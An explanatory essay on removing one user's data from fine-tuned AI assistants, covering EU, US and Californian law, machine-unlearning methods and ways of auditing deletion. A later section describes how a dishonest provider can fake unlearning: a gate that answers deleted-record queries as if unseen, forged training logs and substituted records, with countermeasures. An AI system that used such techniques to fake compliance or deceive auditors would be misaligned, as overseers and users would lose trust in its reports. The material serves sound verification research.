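Many users will want to delete only some of their data. Suppose Ines gets divorced, talks to the assistant about it for three months, and later asks it to forget the subject but keep everything else. Article 17 covers any personal data about her, so she can limit her request this way. The provider can delete the relevant chats and notes individually, but it has to rebuild the adapter from the remaining data.

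The hard part is deciding what relates to the divorce. Ines's messages to her lawyer clearly do, and her new household budget, her search for a smaller flat and an email telling her sister about the custody hearing might. A keyword search for "divorce" would miss most of these. The provider can use a model to suggest related conversations, but Ines should see the list and make the final choice. The EDPB report commends a similar practice, in which organisations let people see their data before they decide what to delete.

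The provider then deletes the chosen chats, along with the notes and training pairs made from them, and trains a new adapter on everything that remains. The new adapter has to start with B set to zero, as the first one did. The provider can't save time by continuing from the current adapter, because the chats about the divorce have already changed its weights, and further training on other subjects doesn't reliably undo that. The provider can stop using the old adapter as soon as Ines asks, and the assistant can use her remaining text notes until the new one is ready. Afterwards the provider deletes the old adapter and every checkpoint from after the first conversation about the divorce.

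Rebuilding the adapter takes two minutes of computing time and costs almost nothing, provided the old conversations still exist. A provider that deletes chats after 30 days protects privacy in one respect but can no longer rebuild the adapter. It could return to a checkpoint from before the divorce, losing everything the adapter has learned since, or delete the adapter altogether. When a controller can't identify the people in its training data, the CNIL doesn't require it to keep the data just to make later retraining possible. That reasoning doesn't apply to Ines, because the provider files her chats under her name. The provider should let her choose between keeping her history for future corrections and having a shorter history with an adapter that she can only delete whole.

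Instructing the assistant never to mention the divorce would be simpler but would not delete the information, because the instruction is itself a record of the divorce and the adapter still contains whatever it learned. Even the rebuilt adapter may contain hints of the divorce from the conversations she keeps, such as meal plans for one. The provider should warn her of this when it shows her the list.

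### When a court orders the provider to keep data

In May 2025 US Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including those of chats that users had deleted. The New York Times was suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and argued that deleted chats might contain evidence that ChatGPT reproduced its articles. The order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts but not the enterprise version. OpenAI objected, but a district judge upheld the order in June. The general duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI had to keep what it had already saved.

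Such an order puts a provider with European users in a difficult position. Article 17's exception for legal obligations covers only EU and member-state law, so an American order doesn't qualify. The exception for legal claims might apply, but it covers only data needed for the claim, and a newspaper's copyright case seems unlikely to need Ines's questions about epilepsy medication.

If Ines's request arrives while an order like this is in force, the provider should keep only what the order covers. An order to preserve output logs does not justify keeping her adapter, notes or training pairs. The provider can move the logs to a separate store that only its lawyers can open, exclude them from all training, and tell Ines what it has kept and why. It also needs an entry in its deletion log that triggers the rest of the deletion when the order ends. In a dispute about what a model memorised, a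 court might want the adapter itself as evidence. Even then, the provider needs only one sealed copy and has no reason to keep loading the adapter.

### American deletion orders and California law

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 17, but its consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has made companies destroy whole models. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, whose photo app used face recognition on users who hadn't agreed to it and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos and the face recognition models it had developed with its users' photos.

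WW, formerly Weight Watchers, settled in 2022 over a diet app that collected data from children as young as eight without their parents' permission. It paid $1.5 million and had to destroy the algorithms built with the data. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using face recognition for surveillance after its system wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. It also had to delete the images and any models derived from them.

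These orders are harsher than Article 17. They cover any model that the company developed even partly with the tainted data, so the FTC doesn't have to settle the most difficult question under Article 17, which is whether the weights contain personal data. It only has to show how the company trained them. The cost of retraining doesn't matter either, since the purpose is to deprive the company of what it gained by breaking the law. But Ines couldn't obtain such an order by writing to the provider. The FTC chooses its cases and acts against unlawful conduct, whereas a European user can demand deletion of data that the company collected lawfully.

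California comes closer to the European approach. Its privacy act lets residents ask a business to delete personal information it collected from them. Since January 2025, the act has specified that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems "capable of outputting personal information". This settles part of what European regulators still dispute. Ines's adapter can't output anything on its own, but the assistant with the adapter loaded can, and a business would have trouble arguing that the definition covers neither.

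The words "collected from" are more open to argument. Ines told the assistant about her epilepsy, so that information qualifies. If the adapter inferred her religion from her shopping lists, the business could reply that it collected only the lists. The statute also leaves open how a business should delete information from weights. *How Do You Delete a User From a Model You Already Fine-Tuned?* (legallayer) reports that legal commentators in California read the act as requiring that the trained model no longer reflect the data, and that they regard full retraining as the reliable method. It adds that no court or regulator there has yet ordered a company to delete a person's data from a model.

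## Removing data from weights that several people share

Suppose Ines changes jobs and asks her old employer to remove her data from the team adapter. The employer can't delete the adapter because her 39 former colleagues still need it. Her conversations also helped train the component that serves a million users. For both, the provider has to produce new weights, either by retraining without her data or by editing the existing weights. Researchers judge every kind of editing by how close its results come to those of retraining.

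### What counts as removal

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) set the strict standard now known as exact unlearning. Under this standard, training a model on data that includes Ines's conversations and then unlearning them must give the same probability distribution over models as using the same training procedure without her conversations from the start.

The definition compares distributions because training is partly random. Two runs on identical data end with different weights, so comparing the unlearned file with a retrained one can't show whether Ines's data was removed. The evidence is the training procedure, because weights trained without her data can't depend on it.

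A provider that plans ahead can make training exactly repeatable. Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, logged the order of the examples, the random seeds and the learning rate throughout training, then replayed the run with the deleted examples blanked out. On a model with 2.8 billion weights, with a random 5 percent of the examples deleted, the replay matched a separately computed reference in every number. An auditor with the same hardware and software could repeat such a deletion and compare the files. But the replay has to start from a checkpoint saved before the first deleted example, which is almost at the beginning if those examples are scattered through the run.

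Approximate unlearning relaxes the standard. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, borrowed the inequality of differential privacy for it. Removal is (ε, δ)-certified if, for every set S of possible models,

Pr[U(M(D)) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with the two probabilities swapped. Retraining from scratch satisfies this with ε and δ both at zero. At a small ε, hardly anyone could tell the edited model from one that never saw Ines's data.

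Edited weights can be numerically close to the retrained ones and still reveal that a person's data was used. Guo and colleagues give the example of a simple model with one weight per training record, where a weight stays at exactly zero if its record was never in the data. An edit that shrinks Ines's weight from 2 to 0.001 removes nearly all of her influence, but anyone who sees the 0.001 can tell that her record was in the data. Certified methods add random noise to hide such traces.

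A model trained with differential privacy satisfies this definition even if the unlearning algorithm U does nothing, but Bourtoule and colleagues don't accept that as unlearning.

Certificates are also hard to get for language models. Guo and colleagues' method works for linear models, and most later proofs assume a convex loss (an error surface shaped like a bowl), which neural networks don't have. *Rewind-to-Delete* (Mu and Klabjan, 2024) doesn't need a convex loss. It returns to an earlier checkpoint, continues training on the remaining data and adds noise. But its guarantee covers only training in which every step uses the entire data set, and nobody trains a large language model that way.

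### Sharded training

Bourtoule and colleagues also proposed the best-known way to make exact unlearning cheaper. They call it SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. For the component that serves everyone, it would work like this:

1. The provider divides its million users into 100 groups, or shards, of 10,000.
2. It trains a separate adapter on each shard, with no exchange between them.
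3. Within a shard, it adds the data in slices and saves a checkpoint before each new slice.
4. To answer a request, it runs all 100 adapters and combines their predictions, for example by averaging.
5. When Ines asks for deletion, it finds her shard, loads the last checkpoint from before her slice, and retrains from there without her.

All of a user's data has to go into the same shard. If the provider assigned individual messages to shards at random, a user with 5,000 messages would almost certainly have some in every shard, and a single deletion request would require retraining on all of them.

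Retraining the whole component costs about $100,000, while retraining one of its 100 shards costs about $1,000. The saving shrinks quickly as requests accumulate. Each request has a 0.99 probability of leaving a given shard unaffected, so the probability that 300 requests all leave it unaffected is 0.99^300, or about 0.05. The expected number of shards to retrain is therefore 100 × (1 − 0.99^300) ≈ 95.

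| Deletion requests in a month | Shards to retrain | Cost if handled together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $1,000 |
| 10 | about 10 | $10,000 |
| 100 | about 63 | $63,000 |
| 300 | about 95 | $95,000 |

Three hundred requests a month would come from only 0.03 percent of the users. If the provider handled each one as it arrived, it would retrain a shard 300 times and pay $300,000, three times the price of starting over. Bourtoule and colleagues found the same limit in their experiments, where sharding stopped saving time once requests exceeded about three times the number of shards.

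Slicing adds little speed. For one deletion request at a random position, it makes retraining at most 1.5 times as fast on average. When a shard has several requests, retraining starts at the earliest affected slice.

More shards would raise the limit, but each adapter would then learn from fewer people. With 20 shards, Bourtoule and colleagues lost less than 2 percentage points of accuracy on simple tasks. On ImageNet, a set of photos in 1,000 categories, they lost 19 points, and retraining was only 1.36 times as fast. Starting from a pretrained model helped a lot, and the loss was about 4 points in a test with ten shards and 100 categories. An adapter always starts from a pretrained model, so the 4-point loss is probably the better guide.

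Step 4 is a more serious problem for a language model, because running 100 adapters for every token takes about 100 times the computation. Averaging the adapters' weights into one would avoid that, but *AdapterSwap* (Fleshman and Van Durme, 2024) reports poor results from averaging all its adapters, each trained on text from a different website. Averaging even two raised perplexity, which is roughly the number of words the model is choosing between at each step. Compared with using the single best-matching adapter, perplexity rose from 4.2 to 14.4 on the Falcon model and from 3.1 to 588 on Gemma.

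Their solution is to pick one adapter per request, and deletion then works well. After they removed documents and retrained the affected adapter, perplexity on those documents rose from 1.4–2.9 to 11.9–25.8, depending on the base model. Retraining one adapter took as little as an eightieth of the time needed for the full data set. But picking an adapter by subject requires sorting the data by subject, which would spread Ines's data across many shards because she writes about budgets, travel and her health.

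Two newer designs try to avoid retraining at the moment of deletion. *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues, 2024) ties slices to layers. With 32 layers and eight slices, the provider would train the adapter's top four layers on slice 1, the next four on slices 1 and 2, and so on. If Ines is in slice 7, the provider switches off the eight layers that saw her data and keeps the other 24. If she is in slice 1, it has to switch off all 32, so it trains several copies in advance with the slices in different orders and uses the copy least affected by the deletion. This would let the provider stop using her data within seconds and retrain later.

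*Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics* (Tavory, Gade and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that stores most of what a model learns as sums, so that data can be deleted by subtraction. A small fixed part still needs a full rebuild in about one deletion out of 200. The faster of the method's two versions came within 2 points of SISA's accuracy on 11 of 15 tasks, and on tasks with few categories its expected deletion time was 4 to 483 times shorter. These tasks don't involve generating text, so the method doesn't yet help with an assistant's weights.

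### Editing the weights instead

When retraining costs too much, the provider can fine-tune the existing weights to remove the influence of specific data. This requires a forget set, here Ines's conversations, and usually a retain set of text the model should still handle well.

**Gradient ascent** runs training backwards. Ordinary training raises the probability p(y|x) that the model gives to the text y after the prompt x, and gradient ascent lowers it by minimizing

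L = E[log p(y|x)]

averaged over the forget set. It changes whichever weights make her text likely, including those that everyone else's text relies on. Its flaw is visible in the formula. As p approaches zero, log p falls without limit, so the procedure always finds something more to gain and carries on until the model breaks. A common variant adds ordinary training on the retain set to hold the rest of the model in place.

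**Negative preference optimization** (NPO) treats the forget set as examples of bad answers. It compares the current probability p with p₀, the probability before unlearning, and minimizes

L = (2/β) × E[log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)]

This loss can't fall below zero. With r = p/p₀, differentiating the loss shows that each example changes the weights as in gradient ascent, but scaled by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). This multiplier starts at 1 and shrinks as the model forgets. At β = 0.1, the value used in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), it falls to 0.02 once the probability of a passage has dropped by a factor of 10²⁰. That drop is less extreme than it sounds, because the probability of a long passage is the product of many token probabilities. *TULIP* (2026) notes that NPO becomes gradient ascent again as β approaches zero. The shrinking multiplier can also stop unlearning too early, and *Explainable LLM Unlearning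 Through Reasoning* (2026) criticizes NPO for leaving unwanted knowledge in place.

**Representation misdirection** (RMU) leaves the output probabilities alone and disturbs the activations inside the model. Let h(x) be the activations at a chosen layer, h₀(x) their values before unlearning, u a fixed random direction, and c and α constants. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) gives the objective as

L = E_forget[‖h(x) − cu‖²] + α × E_retain[‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²]

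The first term pushes the activations for Ines's text towards a meaningless point, so that later layers get no useful information from them. The second keeps the activations for other text where they were. The objective doesn't specify what the model should write instead, so the assistant might produce nonsense whenever somebody mentions Ines. Other methods, described in *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026), train the model to reply "I don't know", which is closer to a filter than to removal.

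*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) is the most useful recent comparison. It tests 12 unlearning methods on four language models, using three kinds of text: what the model should forget, neighbouring material it should keep, and general text. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, where the target was dangerous knowledge of biology and computer security. The researchers then briefly retrained the edited models to see how much of the forgotten material came back.

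| | Gradient ascent | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in quiz accuracy, target | 55% | 29% | 48% |
| Fall in quiz accuracy, neighbouring subjects | 57% | 16% | 28% |
| Perplexity on general text | about 1,000 times higher | 1.1 times higher | unchanged |
| Accuracy regained on the target by retraining | 1 point at most | between 6 and 30 points | 27 points |

Gradient ascent appears to resist retraining only because it wrecked the model. It cut the quiz score by 55 percent, to the level of guessing. Guessing on a four-option quiz scores 25 percent, so the original score was about 56 percent and RMU's loss was about 27 points. RMU kept general ability intact but damaged neighbouring subjects, and brief retraining restored roughly everything it had removed. NPO removed less and still damaged neighbouring subjects. In a team adapter, the neighbouring material is what Ines's colleagues wrote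 about the projects they shared with her.

These figures may be too pessimistic for personal data, because knowledge of biology is spread through a model far more widely than one person's chats. NPO hardly affected neighbouring material when the target was a set of novels, and most methods barely changed the model internally for a set of invented author biographies, the test closest to Ines's case. Ataee and Triantafillou point out that so little change could mean the data was removed cleanly or not removed at all. The results also varied by model. RMU did almost nothing to the 32-billion-weight Qwen3, so a provider has to test a method on its own weights rather than rely on someone else's results.

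Methods without a certificate can do badly on the formal scale. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) used membership inference to calculate the smallest ε that could truthfully be claimed for each method. On a small image classifier, it was about 80 for gradient ascent and for plain fine-tuning on the remaining data. At ε = 80, a probability may differ by a factor of more than 10³⁴, which is effectively no limit. A method with a proof for convex losses reached 142.5, because the classifier's loss isn't convex and the proof didn't apply. On a small text model trained on Shakespeare, gradient ascent scored only 0.17. Methods whose proofs did apply scored near zero at strict settings. One of them also scored near zero when the researchers set its target ε to 100,000, so a low score from this audit is weak evidence of removal.

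### When the model keeps learning

If the provider updates the component every night, it has a chain of versions rather than one model. Graßhoff and colleagues warn that an erasure request aimed at one version affects every later one and may set off a cascade of further erasures.

Suppose Ines joined on 1 January and asks for deletion on 1 October. The provider has made 273 versions of the weights since she joined. It can delete the old ones, but the current version descends from all of them. To remove her data exactly, it has to return to the checkpoint of 31 December and repeat nine months of updates without her. For a user who joined last week, it would have to repeat only a week of updates. But with 300 requests a month, at least one probably comes from someone who has used the service since the start, so the provider would have to go back that far.

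The private adapters trained on top of the shared component also adjusted to its contents, so by the strict definition, removing Ines means retraining a million strangers' adapters too. The trace of her in each one must be minute, and a regulator is unlikely to insist on retraining them, but the provider may have to spend the $100,000 anyway to fit the adapters to the new component. That would remove most of the benefit of sharding, since retraining a single shard changes the component for everyone. A provider can avoid this by training private adapters directly on the frozen base model.

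Approximate unlearning works especially badly with nightly updates. Ataee and Triantafillou cite studies in which harmless further training, in one case a single step, restored what a model seemed to have forgotten. Nightly updates are further training too, so if the provider erased Ines's traces on Monday, the updates could restore some of them by Friday without using her data again.

The best remedy is to keep the chain of updates short. The provider can do this by retraining from the frozen base model every two months, which would also meet the legal deadline, and then discarding the old chain with all its checkpoints. Handling a deletion request then never involves updates made before the last restart.

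### Side effects

Graßhoff and colleagues report that a model's general performance may deteriorate exponentially as a provider unlearns more data, a problem researchers call catastrophic unlearning. It is unclear whether a provider could cite this as a reason to refuse a deletion request. The damage may also affect some users more than others. For example, if three of the few users who write in Portuguese leave, removing their data may make the assistant worse for those who remain.

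Unlearning may also weaken safe behaviour, but there is less evidence for this. Ataee and Triantafillou tested knowledge and fluency, but not whether the edited models still refused harmful requests. The risk is plausible because these methods are a form of fine-tuning, which can erode safety training even when the data is harmless. *Beyond Forgetting* also reports that misdirecting a model's representations can bring out side behaviours. A provider should therefore repeat its safety tests on an unlearned model before releasing it.

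Deletion can expose the person who asked for it. Suppose a model stored only the average salary of the 40 team members, 50,000 euros. After Ines leaves, the average of the other 39 is 49,500. Anyone who knows both figures can work out that her salary was 40 × 50,000 − 39 × 49,500 = 69,500 euros. It is much harder to recover data from a neural network than from an average, but Graßhoff and colleagues cite studies in which attackers with access to a model before and after unlearning identified the deleted records more reliably, and in some cases reconstructed them.

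Exact unlearning doesn't prevent this, because it is defined by comparing the new model with one that never saw Ines's data, not with the old model. Her colleagues used the old model every day and may have saved its answers, and they know who left and when. The provider can reduce the risk by deleting the old adapter everywhere, never handing out the adapter file, and removing her data as part of the next regular update, so that new documents and other changes make the effect of the removal harder to isolate.

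### Choosing a method

A provider should retrain from scratch whenever it still has the data and can afford the computation. Retraining the team adapter costs $4, far less than paying an engineer to set up and test a more complex method. Sharding the 40 people's data would save only a few dollars and would weaken the adapter.

Sharding makes sense for a component that is expensive to retrain and receives few deletion requests. With 100 shards, 30 requests a month would affect about 26 shards, so sharding avoids nearly three quarters of the retraining. At 100 requests it avoids about a third, and at 300 almost none. The provider also needs a way to combine the shards without ruining the answers, and private adapters that don't depend on the component. If any of these conditions fails, the provider does better to collect requests and retrain the whole component on a fixed schedule.

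Approximate removal is for weights that the provider can't retrain in time or at all, such as a large base model or a component whose training data no longer exists. NPO or RMU with a retain set is a more sensible starting point than gradient ascent. The provider should repeat the edit after every later update and leave Ines's data out of the next full training run. It should tell her only that it has reduced her data's influence on the model, because it can't show that the influence is gone.

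## Checking that the data is gone

On 2 October the provider tells Ines that it has deleted her adapter. She may want to know whether the file is gone, whether the assistant still behaves as if it knew her, and why she should believe the provider on either point. Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. The provider could delete her file while the shared component still makes the assistant suggest quiet venues to her. It could also leave the file on a disk and filter the assistant's answers so that the assistant seems to know nothing about her. Even if the file is gone and the assistant no longer behaves as if it knew her, the provider may have no way to convince her of this.

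To confirm that an adapter file is gone, the provider has to check its disks, backups and key store against its inventory. Talking to the assistant can't confirm this, because an adapter that no server loads has no effect on its answers. Most published tests examine the model's behaviour instead of storage.

### A deletion test with a known answer

The Separable Expert Architecture reveals how weak such tests are. No user's data ever changes its shared parts, so a perfect test would pass every comparison. The test Schneider and colleagues used passed 82 percent of comparisons on Phi-3.5-mini and 89 percent on Llama-3.1-8B.

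The test takes the share of the output that each token t makes up, P(t) in the new answers and Q(t) in the stored baseline, and computes the KL divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) × ln(P(t)/Q(t))

The sum runs over all tokens and is zero if the shares are identical. Random sampling alone produced about 0.15 nats, so the threshold of twice this noise came to 0.30 nats. The researchers also calculated the pass rate for other thresholds:

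| Threshold, in units of noise | Phi-3.5-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 17% |
| 1.5 | 51% | 60% |
| 2 | 82% | 89% |
| 2.5 | 93% | 98% |
| 3 | 97% | 99% |

The weights are the same in every row, so the pass rate mostly reflects how much noise the tester chooses to ignore. Schneider and colleagues attribute the failures to random variation, which must be right if the shared parts contain no user data. They are less convincing when they describe the scores as two separate groups, with passes below 0.30 nats, failures above it and nothing ambiguous in between. The boundary is their own threshold, and many scores lie just above it, since moving it to 2.5 units lets through another 9 to 11 percent of comparisons.

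A pass rate also means little unless we know how often the test passes while the user's file is still loaded. If it passed 60 percent of the time with the file loaded, a pass on Phi-3.5-mini would multiply the odds that the file was absent by only 1.4.

This test can barely detect a single leftover fact. Suppose a remaining trace of Ines made "epilepsy" one token in every 10,000, up from one in 10 million. That thousandfold increase would add only about 0.0006 nats, a five-hundredth of the threshold. A pass also can't show that anyone deleted anything, because the protocol runs the check before it deletes the file, when the file is merely not loaded. At best, a pass shows that the system works normally without the file.

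A provider can run a much more precise check on its own servers. It can compare the model's next-token probabilities with those of the base model, which should match almost exactly because no words are chosen at random. Better still, it can compare digests, which are short strings computed from a file that, for practical purposes, change whenever any part of the file changes. If the digests match, the weights in use are those of the base model. But this only works when the provider knows which file it should end up with, and there is no such file for shared weights that it has edited to remove Ines's influence.

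### Looking for traces of one person

Membership inference is the standard test for edited weights. An attack typically compares how well the model predicts a record with how well a model that had never seen the record would be expected to predict it. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) runs a collection of such attacks on models fine-tuned with LoRA, using medical questions as a stand-in for sensitive data. It rates each attack by AUC, the chance that the attack gives a random training record a higher score than a random record from outside the training data, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

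The result for a single message is weak evidence, since the attack on small adapters in *JUMP* never scored above 0.675. But Ines wrote thousands of messages, and the auditor can average over them. If an attack has an AUC of 0.6 on one message and its errors are independent, averaging its scores over 100 messages raises the AUC to about 0.99. In practice the errors are not independent. For comparison, the auditor also needs some of Ines's messages that the provider never trained on, and if those are more recent, their scores may differ only because she was writing about other things.

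A high score after deletion is good evidence that the deletion failed, but a low score is weaker evidence that it worked. *LoRA-Leak* attributes the threat mainly to overfitting, where a model does much better on its training data than on other text. An adapter that learned Ines's habits without overfitting could therefore score low and still retain them.

Planted records, or canaries, give cleaner results. Suppose Ines mentions several times that the code to her garden shed is 481973, which she made up. After the deletion, an auditor ranks all million six-digit codes by the probability the model gives them. If the model kept no trace of her code, the chance that it would rank first is one in a million. *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested a version for image classifiers, in which users add a pattern of pixels to some pictures and label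 them wrongly. If the provider deleted nothing, the chance that the verifier would wrongly conclude the data was gone was below one in 10¹⁹.

Language models are harder to test this way. Graßhoff and colleagues cite studies in which canary audits had difficulty finding memorised data and the results depended heavily on the wording of the canary and the prompt. They also object that planting canaries requires control over the training data, which the company answering a deletion request may not have. That matters less for an assistant that trains on chats, since Ines writes the training data herself. The auditor has to confirm before the deletion that the model learned the code, because otherwise its absence afterwards isn't evidence of deletion. A provider that notices strange numbers can also remove them and leave the rest of her data in place.

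An auditor can also question the model, but the answer may depend on how the question is asked. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which unlearned models revealed content they were supposed to have forgotten when someone rephrased the question, translated it, or added a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's restrictions).

What the auditor tests for matters just as much. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested a model of 7 billion weights that was supposed to forget a set of BBC News articles. After unlearning with NPO and a retain set, the model scored 0.3 out of 100 for reciting the articles word for word. It scored 46.1 for answering questions about them, higher than the 38.6 it got on material it was meant to remember. A provider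 that searched only for copied sentences would have wrongly reported that the unlearning had worked.

### Knowledge that comes back

Some tests alter the model and then check again for the data. The simplest alteration is quantization, which rounds weights to fewer bits so that the model takes up less memory. Many providers do this anyway before deploying a model. Across the unlearned models that Wang and colleagues examined, about 13 percent of the original knowledge of the news articles remained at full precision, and about 54 percent remained after rounding to 4 bits.

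*QUAIL* (2026) explains that this happens because unlearning often changes each weight by less than half a rounding step, so the old and new values frequently round to the same number. Suppose the weights in a matrix range from −0.1 to 0.1. At 4 bits the step is about 0.014, so a change of 0.002 has about a one in seven chance of changing the rounded value. At 8 bits the step is about 0.0008, so the same change always alters the rounded value. This fits the results in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026), where 8-bit models stayed close to full precision and 4-bit models did worst.

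Rounding the weights undoes less of the unlearning with newer methods. *KUDA* (2026) reports that forgotten knowledge did not consistently return at 4 or 8 bits. The method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) also kept most of its effect, although the score on questions about the forgotten news articles rose from 19.4 to 28.8. A provider therefore has to test the rounded model that users get. The problem shouldn't arise if the provider rounds only the base model and keeps a retrained adapter separate at full precision.

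Further training can also restore forgotten knowledge, even when the training data is unrelated to it. Yoon and colleagues took a model that had learned facts about 200 invented authors, made it forget ten of those authors, then trained it briefly on one of two harmless sets of questions. One set was about the same ten authors but never asked for their names. The other asked for the names of different authors, in the same wording as the forgotten questions. Training on the similarly worded questions restored the forgotten names far more reliably. In one comparison, it did so after a few steps, while training on the questions about the ten forgotten authors recovered nothing.

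Their explanation is that unlearning had mainly suppressed the stock phrase "The full name of the author is" and left the name after it relatively intact. Once training restored the phrase, the model produced the name again. By the same logic, a forgotten sentence such as "Ines takes lamotrigine for epilepsy" could return after the provider trains on "Paul takes ibuprofen for headaches". Rewording the targeted questions in many ways before unlearning largely prevented this.

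*BLUR* (2025) found that deleted knowledge returns more readily when the model is then trained on text about a related subject. Yoon and colleagues noticed that the benchmark's sets of related text were larger and so got more training steps. When they gave every set the same number of steps, most of the difference disappeared. On questions about Harry Potter, even "Lorem ipsum" filler text restored the knowledge about as well as related text did.

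If a fact returns, that doesn't prove the model had kept it. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) ran the same extra training on models of knowledge graphs (networks of linked facts) that had been retrained without the data, and those models also recovered facts. A model may be able to infer Ines's diagnosis from what her colleagues wrote. The fair comparison is therefore with a model retrained without her data. Retraining the team adapter this way costs only $4, but a provider that has the retrained adapter should use it and discard the edited one.

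### Why the weights can't prove it

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that inspecting a model's final weights cannot prove that it has unlearned a person's data, because training with or without that data could have produced the same weights.

Each training step averages the changes suggested by a batch of b examples. If the changes suggested by single examples have variance σ², the chance that a batch average lies further than ε from the mean is at most σ²/(bε²). When batches are large enough, nearly all of them move the weights in nearly the same way. A dishonest provider can therefore edit the log of its original training run, replacing each batch that contained Ines's messages with a different batch that has almost the same effect. This substitution, called forging, leaves the weights unchanged but makes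 the log describe a run without her messages. In a small test with handwritten digits, a random search found substitute batches of 1,000 images that reproduced the recorded weights to within about 10⁻⁶.

Thudi and colleagues conclude that whether a model has unlearned data depends on how the provider produced its weights, and that an auditor has to examine that procedure.

Forging a log only works if the auditor tolerates small errors when repeating a step. Some tolerance is often necessary because different chips round differently. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured these rounding errors on several types of network, including transformers, the type used in language models. Existing forging methods often produced errors several orders of magnitude larger, so an auditor who sets the tolerance at the level of the rounding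 errors would catch them. An auditor with the original hardware and software can set the tolerance to zero.

The forger also needs suitable substitute data. *The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) proves that, for a broad class of models, the set of data points that can imitate a given step to within ε shrinks in proportion to ε^((d−r)/2), where d is the number of dimensions of the data and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. With d − r = 100 and ε = 0.01, that factor is 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Ordinary records would practically never fit, and specially made ones would look odd enough for a statistical test to detect. However, a forger searches deliberately, and the proofs treat data as continuous, whereas text is made of discrete tokens.

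Forging is therefore much harder than it looked in 2021, but weights still don't come with a list of the data that produced them. There is one useful exception, which again depends on the process. If the provider gave an outside party a digest of the base model in December and Ines signed up in January, a matching digest proves that those weights contain nothing from her conversations.

### How a dishonest provider can pass

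The provider controls almost everything an auditor sees. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of verification methods, assumes that the provider can manipulate the training data, the record of updates, the audit logs and the final model.

The easiest way to fake deletion is to fake the model's answers. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, built a gate that detects queries about the records in a deletion request and answers them as the model would for data it has never seen. All other queries go to the unchanged model. For requests to forget a whole category, they adjusted only the final layer. Verifiers that checked outputs accepted these fakes about 97 percent of the time.

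Their own verifier compares the old and new models' activations on the deleted records and on similar records that should have stayed. It rejected more than 99 percent of the fakes and judged 95 to 99 percent of submissions correctly. But they tested it only on image classifiers. They also assume that the auditor's software faithfully runs the model the provider submits, and that model may not be the one users get. The verifier also needs the old model and the deleted records, so to prove that it has removed Ines's data from the model, the provider would have to keep a copy of that data until the check is over.

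Zhang and colleagues went further, with a method that passes both canary checks and a full replay of training with no tolerance for error. The provider retrains without the deleted records but replaces each one with its closest match among other users' records. The training log is accurate, but the choice of replacements still carries some information about the deleted records.

A provider has little reason to use this attack, because it takes slightly longer than honest retraining and, on balanced data, preserves almost nothing of what the model learned from the deleted data. On one set of photos, the original model scored 100 on the deleted pictures, an honestly retrained one scored 83.6, and the dishonest one scored between 82.4 and 83.8. The same researchers' cheaper attack, which forges the old log, kept the full score of 100. But it failed the canary check, and Suliman and colleagues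 found that this kind of substitution produces errors well above hardware noise. An auditor who combines canaries with a strict replay would probably catch the cheaper attack.

### Evidence about the process

A signed training log lists the data, settings and intermediate checkpoints of a run. Signing takes almost no compute and shows that nobody has changed the log since, but not that the log was accurate when it was signed. To check that, somebody has to repeat the training. Repeating all of it takes as much compute as the original run, but repeating a random sample may be enough.

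The component for all users, for example, is trained on 1.5 trillion tokens in batches of a million, or 1.5 million steps. If Ines's text came from 1,000 conversations and the provider went through them three times, it may appear in 3,000 of those steps. An auditor who repeats 1,500 random steps has a 95 percent chance of repeating at least one of them, for about $100 of computing time. The provider would have to save the weights and the optimizer's working data at every step, and the weights alone would take about 13 terabytes. The check also depends on a tolerance strict enough to expose a forged step.

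The provider should deposit a digest of its training list with an outside party before it trains, so that it can't invent a cleaner list afterwards. *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* (2025) suggests using a shared ledger for this in systems where many devices train one model. For a single provider, a regulator or a timestamping service would be enough.

Attested hardware reduces the need to repeat the run. The chip executes the training program in a sealed area and signs a statement of which program it ran on which input. Zhang and colleagues describe one such scheme that uses Intel's SGX technology. The provider has to move its training onto suitable machines, and the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer. The statement covers only that run, so it can't show whether a copy of the old adapter remains on another server.

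Cryptographic proofs remove the need to trust a manufacturer. A provider can generate a short proof that it carried out a computation correctly, and anyone can check the proof without repeating the work. *zkUnlearner* (2025) applies this to exact unlearning using zero-knowledge proofs, which reveal neither the model nor other people's data, and adds defences against the known ways of forging a log. Generating such proofs takes far more computation than the training itself. If a proof cost a thousand times as much as training, it would cost $4,000 for the team adapter and $100 million for the shared component. Thudi and colleagues point out that a provider could still run the computation on forged data and prove that it used that data, so the auditor needs evidence of where the data came from.

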